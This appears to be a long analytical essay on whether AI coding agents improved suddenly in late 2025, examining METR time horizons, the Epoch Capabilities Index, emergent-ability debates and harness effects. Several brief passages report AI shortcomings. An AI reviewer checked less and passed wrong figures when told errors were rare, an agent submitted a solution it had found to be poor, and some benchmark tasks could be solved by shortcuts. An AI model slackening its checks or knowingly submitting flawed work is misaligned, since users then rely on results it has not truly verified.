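A gain has to be much larger to feel like a breakthrough. According to One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 72% of these tasks, enough to save about three hours on a seven-hour job. That figure includes ties, while the earlier ones count only wins, so we can't compare them to measure how much the models improved in between.

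The break-even point also depends on how much time a failure adds. If a failure adds *F* minutes on average, delegation saves time when *p* is greater than 1 − (*T* − *r*)/*F*. A failed attempt may leave code that takes only 30 minutes to fix. The first user then spends at most 50 minutes on a one-hour task, and saves time even if the agent's code always needs fixing.

Failures that nobody catches have the opposite effect. Suppose the user misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later, while the others take an hour to redo. The average failure then takes 114 minutes to fix. The success rate the first user needs rises from 33% to 65%, and the rate the second needs rises from 67% to 82%, so neither should delegate to an agent that succeeds 61% of the time.

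A tool can also seem to cross the threshold because its users check its work less. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked the figures in short business briefs. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their true number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true error rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment doesn't show that people behave the same way. But if the praise for Opus 4.5 led programmers to check less, they would have worked faster at once and had to deal with the missed errors later.

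### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether apparent jumps in AI were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, but the version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

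In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps came from how researchers scored the models. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. By the same compounding formula, with digits in place of steps, raising a model's accuracy on each of five digits from 50% to 90% raises its share of correct answers from 3% to 59%. Quanta Magazine reported that when the scoring gave credit for partly correct answers, the models' ability to add improved gradually with size.

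Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, warning that all-or-nothing scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They considered this explanation incomplete because they also found jumps on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

Later experiments support both sides in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores, such as the probability a model gave to the right answer, on two multiple-choice exams. Performance still began to rise only once the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous score, so chance in training can affect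 whether a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness and discusses a theory that many small, abrupt gains add up to smooth overall progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains in ability are.

So all-or-nothing scoring can create the appearance of a jump, but real jumps also occur. These experiments mostly compared models of different sizes or at different stages of training, so they can't show whether the jump programmers experienced in late 2025 was real or apparent. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for someone using a coding agent, though. A program that gets 49 of 50 steps right but refunds the wrong amount still needs fixing before the shop can use it.

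### Different users, different dates

If ability had risen at a steady pace, programmers should have crossed their thresholds at different times. Suppose two programmers each delegate one-hour tasks of 50 steps, but one spends 20 minutes per task on instructions and checking and the other spends 40. By the simple formulas, delegation starts to save the first programmer time when the agent's error rate falls below 2.2% per step, and the second when it falls below 0.8%. If error rates halve every seven months, the second programmer reaches that point ten months after the first.

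Real programmers differ in more ways than this. Their tasks vary in length, and an undetected bug does far more harm in a payment system than in a weekend project. They also vary in patience, and someone who gave up on agents after a bad week in the spring might not try again until long after the tools had become worth using.

New releases bring some of these dates together, because everyone can get the new model on the same day. But Opus 4.5 came out only eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. On a steady trend, it would have contained about two months of improvement, and if people's thresholds were spread evenly over a year, only about a sixth of people would have crossed theirs when it came out. The programmers who wrote about the change did similar work, which would narrow the spread. Anyone who had crossed in June also had less reason to write about it in December.

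Even so, steady improvement alone doesn't explain well why so many people named the same few weeks. Either the new models improved by more than the earlier trend, or many people tried the tools at the same time, perhaps during the Christmas holiday. But newcomers can't be the whole explanation, because Karpathy and Lambert already used coding agents regularly and still noticed a marked change that winter.

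## Did measured ability rise faster than its earlier trend?

The coding models released at the end of 2025 mostly do not lie well above the trend fitted to earlier models, as they should if ability had jumped. Claude Opus 4.5 was above the trend on one set of tasks but at or below it on another, and both results are too noisy to settle the question. There is stronger evidence that progress sped up in 2024, a year before programmers spoke of a threshold. There are also signs that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025.

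### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in coding agents is METR's *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which starts with a suite of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from a few seconds to more than 20 hours, and a program can check each result.

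METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.

An agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in an analysis that METR (2026) published in March. In a slightly simpler form, it is

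*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. METR picks the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), so it depends on both numbers. An agent with a 50% horizon of 300 minutes has an 80% horizon of 53 minutes if β is 0.8, but only 30 minutes if β is 0.6.

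A five-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for five hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among five-hour tasks, rather than being about even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around its horizon on METR's original suite, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task. A programmer who knows a code base well might finish a "five-hour" job in it much sooner, so an agent with a five-hour horizon would save that programmer less than five hours.

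### From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5

METR has tested GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, on two versions of its task suite. The original had 170 tasks and the replacement has 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the larger suite in January 2026, reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the new one. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original and 320 minutes on the new one.

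On the original suite, the horizon doubled in about 102 days. On the new suite it grew by half, a pace that would double it in 188 days. Whether these rates are fast depends on the earlier trend, which METR fitted over three periods. The table extends each fitted trend from GPT-5 to show the horizon it predicts for Opus 4.5.

| Trend fitted to models from | Original suite: doubling time | Prediction for Opus 4.5 | Time Horizon 1.1: doubling time | Prediction for Opus 4.5 |
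|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 on | 196 days | 203 minutes | 196 days | 315 minutes |
| 2023 on | 165 days | 218 minutes | 131 days | 381 minutes |
| 2024 on | 109 days | 276 minutes | 89 days | 500 minutes |
| **METR's estimate** | | **289 minutes** | | **320 minutes** |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 beat all three predictions, though it only just beat the trend since 2024. On the new tasks it matched the slowest trend and fell short of the others. The two suites disagree mainly because of GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, while that of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. METR considers the new suite better, which counts somewhat against a jump. (Opus 4.5 was also one of the models in the fits, so the test is slightly circular.)

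Both comparisons are weak evidence. On the new suite, METR's 95% interval is 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. If the two errors were independent, the true ratio of Opus 4.5's time to GPT-5's could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4, a range that includes all three predictions. The errors are partly shared because both models attempted the same tasks, but Thomas Kwa writes in a January note on the measure's limits (METR 2026) that this makes the error bars for comparisons only "a bit smaller". He sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

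On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 5.3 hours to about 4.9. Opus 4.5 beat the trend since 2023 only if the correction also lowered GPT-5's estimate by more than a fifth, and a fifth is about the largest change METR reports for any recent model. GPT-5.2, which followed in December, has a corrected horizon of 5.9 hours. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the doubling time was between 120 and 174 days, depending on how far the correction lowered GPT-5's estimate. That is close to the trend since 2023 and slower than the trend since 2024.

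The long-run trend is much better established than any of these single steps. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data can therefore show that agents improved exponentially for years, but not whether autumn 2025 was unusual.

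### Was Opus 4.5 more reliable?

Karpathy praised the new models for staying coherent and persisting through long tasks. A programmer deciding whether to hand over a job cares more about whether a model usually succeeds than whether it succeeds half the time, so the 80% horizon seems a better test of his claim than the 50% horizon. On the original suite, the 80% horizon rose only from about 25 minutes for GPT-5 to 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon doubled.

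Taken at face value, these measurements mean that Opus 4.5 could sometimes complete much longer tasks than GPT-5 but was no more reliable on short ones. That would fit some of what users described. Woolf, for instance, tried to stump the new models with jobs that would have taken him months, and an agent whose success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer will occasionally complete such a job. It fits badly with Orosz's experience that the agent's work on medium-sized tasks needed little more than review.

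The flat 80% horizon may be an artifact of the curve fit, though. The figures imply a slope of about 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.5, and Barry found in an analysis for METR that the slope is the least reliable part of the fit. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When Barry gave Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next model, perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

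Barry also compared different curves by fitting each one without a group of related tasks, then predicting the results on that group. The version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon must grow in proportion to the 50% horizon, so it would have roughly doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The apparent standstill could be an artefact of estimating a separate slope for each model from too little data.

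METR's published comparison of the two suites covers only the 50% horizons, so it doesn't show whether the standstill also appears on the new tasks. By February 2026 reliability had clearly improved. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, more than twice the older estimate for Opus 4.5, though part of the difference comes from the change of suite and the correction.

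### What other tests showed

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, covers many more kinds of work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single test is a poor guide to long-run progress because it can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or between models that have all mastered it. The paper's method combines many tests into one scale. It uses the scores of models that took both an easy test and a hard one to estimate how much the tests differ in difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

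According to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, on 11 December. By this measure, progress in late 2025 was almost exactly on trend, with a gain of 5.1 points over those 126 days compared with an expected 4.8.

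But the gain was uneven. From August to mid-November the best score rose by only 0.3 points. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 153.1 on 18 November, and GPT-5.2 Pro added two more points 23 days later. Together, they brought about four months of ordinary progress in under four weeks. Users of OpenAI's models saw a similar jump. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, no better than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 a month later. This gives some support to Steinberger's claim that the big step came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI was only catching up with the trend.

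The ECI gives no such support to Opus 4.5, the model that most witnesses named. It scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5 three and a half months earlier. Perhaps people liked its price, its manner or the harness around it. Or the ECI may give too little weight to long programming jobs. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares the ECI with a similar index that Anthropic keeps. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the differences among top models on the ECI.

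Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, also look close to trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% in October 2024 and GPT-5.2 solved 80.0% in December 2025, an average gain of about 2.3 percentage points a month. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1 did a month earlier. That is about 1.4 points, or seven problems, more than the average monthly gain, a difference that chance or a better harness could easily explain.

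### A faster trend since 2024

METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later, which suggests progress had already accelerated before late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April with four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

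A single straight line gave poor predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. (Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling would give a straight line.) The best predictions came from two lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, another name for "thinking" models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

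Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the acceleration, since developers began using much more of it at about that time. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, which dominate the three measures that sped up. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. However, developers also began letting models reason for much longer before each answer, so the data can't isolate the effect of training.

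Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest the same thing. A model's *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

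The time horizon may exaggerate the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes on the new suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in February 2025. This could explain some of the rapid doubling since 2024. By the same reasoning, a doubling in late 2025 represented a larger gain in ability than one in 2024. Epoch also found an acceleration on the ECI and the mathematics index, so the uneven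 difficulty of METR's scale can't fully explain the acceleration.

The earlier acceleration matters for the threshold debate because people reach their break-even points closer together in time when ability rises faster. Earlier calculations of when delegation becomes worthwhile assumed that horizons double every seven months, but at the pace since 2023 they double in a little over four. Two programmers who would have reached their break-even points ten months apart at the old pace would reach them about seven months apart at the new one. People would therefore still notice the change months apart, rather than all within the same few weeks.

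### When METR's tasks ran out

Models released after December could in principle show whether a faster trend began in late 2025. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR's corrected estimate of its horizon is 12 hours, up from 4.9, which implies a doubling time of under two months. But Barry found that the estimate drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the high scores on them seem genuine. They came almost entirely from four tasks about optimising AI systems, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Without the public tasks, the doubling time returns to about four months, so whether the estimates show an acceleration depends on a handful of tasks.

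METR was running out of difficult tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, it needs shorter and longer tasks, including many that the agent fails. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. Once an agent could solve most of the long tasks, the estimate depended largely on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Understanding AI). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

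The method is hard to extend to longer tasks, because timing people on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive, and few jobs of that length are self-contained. Other tests of AI research are little help because most of them either have no human results for comparison or report them only at 8 or 40 hours, as METR (2026) noted in July. METR has also explored other ways to measure agents, and a survey listed in its *Notes* covers measures of how performance changes with the amount spent on a task.

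In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), including an updated time horizon and its own index, the MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

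*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week took three doublings in at most a year. The task suites differ, so the comparison is rough, but the pace after November 2025 looks much like the pace since 2023 or 2024. If the late-2025 models had jumped far ahead of the trend, later growth would have looked slower until the trend caught up, unless the trend itself had become steeper.

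### Did progress speed up again?

The most dramatic sign of a second acceleration is in pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, as a way for companies to compare their progress. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and measure how well each predicts code from OpenAI's code base. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these data for METR. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

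This break came too late to explain what programmers noticed in December. GPT-5.2 appeared two months before it, during the slow period. GPT-5.2 could still have been a jump, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, as it did with o3. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, also notes that pretraining loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

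It is also unclear how much the break reflects progress in general. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up and should level off. The ECI and the MCI show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) points out that this is only a hypothesis, put forward in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

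Evidence from METR fits the timing in the testimony much better. METR examined internal information at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9-fold since that month. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused much of the change, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most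 informative.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) responded to the assessment with a simpler explanation. The ECI shows that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so the best score across all companies did not speed up twice. On this view, Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier, and no new cause is needed.

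Epoch's scores fit this account. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, the score of Anthropic's models rose 5.1 points, or about 9 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose 15.6 points, or about 22 points a year. The rates depend on which models are compared, and each score is uncertain by a couple of points, but the increase in the rate is too large to come from these factors alone.

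A Claude Code user could therefore have experienced a real acceleration while the best available models were improving in line with the earlier trend. On METR's original task suite, Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released eight weeks later, had one of 289 minutes. When METR ran the same tasks through different testing software, the figures were 164 and 270. Even that smaller increase implies a doubling in about 78 days, faster than any of METR's trends, though with the same wide margins of error. Many subscribers moved straight from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 because Anthropic had loosened its limits on Opus.

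## Did the gain come from the model or from the software around it?

Most of the gain that programmers noticed in late 2025 probably came from the new models, but a poorly matched harness could hide much of it. Two tests of Opus 4.5 seem to conflict on how much the harness matters. In one, the score nearly doubled when researchers moved the model from a standard harness to Claude Code. In the other, METR made a similar switch on its own tasks and found no significant difference.

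### Opus 4.5 in two harnesses

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. At its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in the same harnesses to compare them fairly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL's first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000.

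Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, HAL's standard harness for these tasks. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. The HAL team checked his result and published it on 3 December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team also found that its grading had been too strict, for example because it rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. It accepted eight more answers and dropped one task that had become impossible to complete, which raised the score to 95%. The team made these corrections only for the Claude Code run, so the fair comparison is between 42% and 78%.

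| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

Switching from Opus 4.1 in the CORE-Agent harness to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score from 51% to 78%. Changing only the model or only the harness lowers it by 9 points, to 42%, and making the other change then adds 36. Whichever change comes second seems responsible for the gain, so the gain comes from the combination.

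The newer of the two Sonnet models solved more tasks in both harnesses, and Claude Code raised both models' scores by a similar amount.

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so small differences mean little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that rerunning the same agent on 45 hard programming tasks changed about six outcomes. The 9-point differences on CORE-Bench amount to four tasks. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored no better than 42% when it had a larger reasoning budget, so it may not have been better than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. But the 36-point gain amounts to 16 tasks, which is too many for chance to explain.

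Only the right-hand column applies to people who already used Claude Code. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 would have raised their score from 62% to 78%. Moving from Opus 4.1 would have raised it from 42% to 78% and cut the cost of the whole run from $332 to $87, or from about $17.50 to $2.50 per solved task, mostly because Anthropic had lowered the price of Opus. (HAL's cost estimates leave out the discount for text that a model has already processed.) These users would have seen the gain when they switched models, though they might not have seen it in another harness.

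### METR's comparison

METR normally measures time horizons in two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, one run of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action. Some readers suspected that these harnesses made models look weaker than they were in commercial products. METR therefore compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

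To allow for chance, METR used a *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizons for each one. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so METR's best estimates for the two harnesses were almost the same. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Opus 4.5 result does not prove that Claude Code and ReAct are equally good, because time horizons have such wide margins of error that even a sizeable difference could go undetected.

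METR also checked whether the test had been unfair to the commercial harnesses. It quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. It accepted some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It had tested Codex with the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in that harness, but the METR researcher doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. Earlier experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements from the commercial harnesses either.

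### How much do harnesses matter in general?

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses HAL's data on 18 models to estimate how much harnesses matter. HAL typically tests a model on each benchmark twice, once in a general-purpose harness and once in a harness designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal two years of progress at that rate.

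They then predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, and measured how much adding either the model or the harness improved the prediction. The harness improved it more. Model rankings also changed with the harness. On GAIA, a test that combines web searches with reasoning, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the harness changed.

These results can't show what happened in late 2025, because they include too little data on how harnesses changed over time. They also depend heavily on the general-purpose harness that HAL used for comparison, and a weaker one would have made the specialised harnesses look even better. Some specialised harnesses may be so closely fitted to one benchmark that they would do badly on others.

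*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a very different estimate. It ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses only 0.3%. The harness had more effect on cost, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. This helps explain why the two estimates differ, because Gundlach and colleagues compared scores at equal cost. A harness that solves the same tasks for less money counts as better in their analysis but would count as equally good in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

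### Why did CORE-Bench and METR disagree?

A developer can train a model in the harness that its customers will use. During reinforcement learning with that harness's tools, the model can learn the exact format for an edit, when to write a plan and when to start a subagent. The developer can also adjust the harness to suit the model, then train the model again. Another harness may use a different edit format or have no subagents, so some of this training would not help there.

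The HAL team suggested this might be one reason the Claude 4.5 models did so well in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues speculated along the same lines, but said they couldn't tell from their data whether Anthropic was already benefiting from such training. If the training works, it gives companies like Anthropic an advantage over independent harness developers, who can't retrain the models they use.

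*AgencyBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. It tested six models, including Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in its own harness and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's kits for building agents. Opus 4.5 scored 51% in the benchmark's harness, 47% with OpenAI's kit and 71% with Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 also did best with its developer's kit, but only by about one point over the benchmark's harness, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% or 47% in all three. The comparison covered only ten scenarios, each with several tasks. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents have to train small language models, models also did better in their developers' harnesses than in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Liu and Han cite more direct evidence that training can tie a model to one harness. In one experiment, models lost up to 29 percentage points when researchers trained them on work from one harness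 and tested them in another.

But Claude Code had no advantage in METR's test, where this kind of training should also have helped it. Opus 4.5 also did well on SWE-bench Verified without Anthropic's harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, reports that Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the problems when run in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in OpenHands, which is much more elaborate.

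The HAL team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped older models but hindered newer ones. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. They had fixed or removed tasks that contained errors or that an agent could solve by a shortcut, and had added ten new ones.

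| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% (Codex) |

Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, which suggests that the old instructions don't hinder newer models in general. GPT-5.4 did badly there, but most of its deficit disappeared in OpenCode, so it did not need OpenAI's own harness to do much better. The problem seems to lie in particular pairings of model and harness, although the amount of reasoning differed between some of these runs. Testing whether the instructions caused the problem would require removing them from CORE-Agent and running the same models again.

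On the corrected tasks, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 also fell from 36 points to 8, or three tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks in CORE-Agent this time. Only ten tasks were new, so it must have solved at least 22 of the 29 from the original benchmark. In the first test, it had solved only 19 of 45. Faulty tasks and grading therefore probably contributed to the original gap, although the team may also have changed CORE-Agent between the tests. So the first result exaggerates Claude Code's advantage.

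Nadgir and colleagues also found that a harness can change an agent's approach. Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a figure in 62% of CORE-Agent runs but only 3% of Claude Code runs, where it more often used the program's text output. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon a paper's code and rewrite it. Across all harnesses, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% when they rewrote it.

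These habits matter on CORE-Bench because its tasks involve installing and repairing other people's software. METR's tasks are more varied, so a harness that encourages the wrong approach to research code might do less damage there. Other experiments confirm that a harness's effect depends on the tasks. Liu and Han found that one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on 45 hard problems, but only about 2 points higher on 445 easier ones. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research, switching to Claude Code or Codex made little difference to overall performance. The difference in tasks and the faults in the original CORE-Bench probably best explain the conflict, but nobody has checked this by running the same harnesses on both sets of tasks.

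METR also raised the possibility that commercial harnesses do worse without a user, because their developers expect one to check in on the work. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user might have told it to try something else. This could explain why Claude Code had no advantage in METR's test, but not why it did so well on CORE-Bench, where agents also worked alone. It also suggests that both tests may underestimate how useful these harnesses are to a programmer who answers questions and corrects mistakes.

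### New models in the same harness

The effect of the new models is easier to see when the harness stays the same. In mini-SWE-agent, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. That gain did not depend on Claude Code, but it took nine months, so it does not show a sudden rise in November. In Codex, GPT-5 solved 33 of the 39 corrected CORE-Bench tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 34, and GPT-5.2 solved 37. The last increase fits Steinberger's report of a big improvement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but chance could easily explain a difference of three tasks.

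A good harness also can't make up for a weak model. In *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Claude Code, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in the same harness. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs stopped early without producing a usable result.

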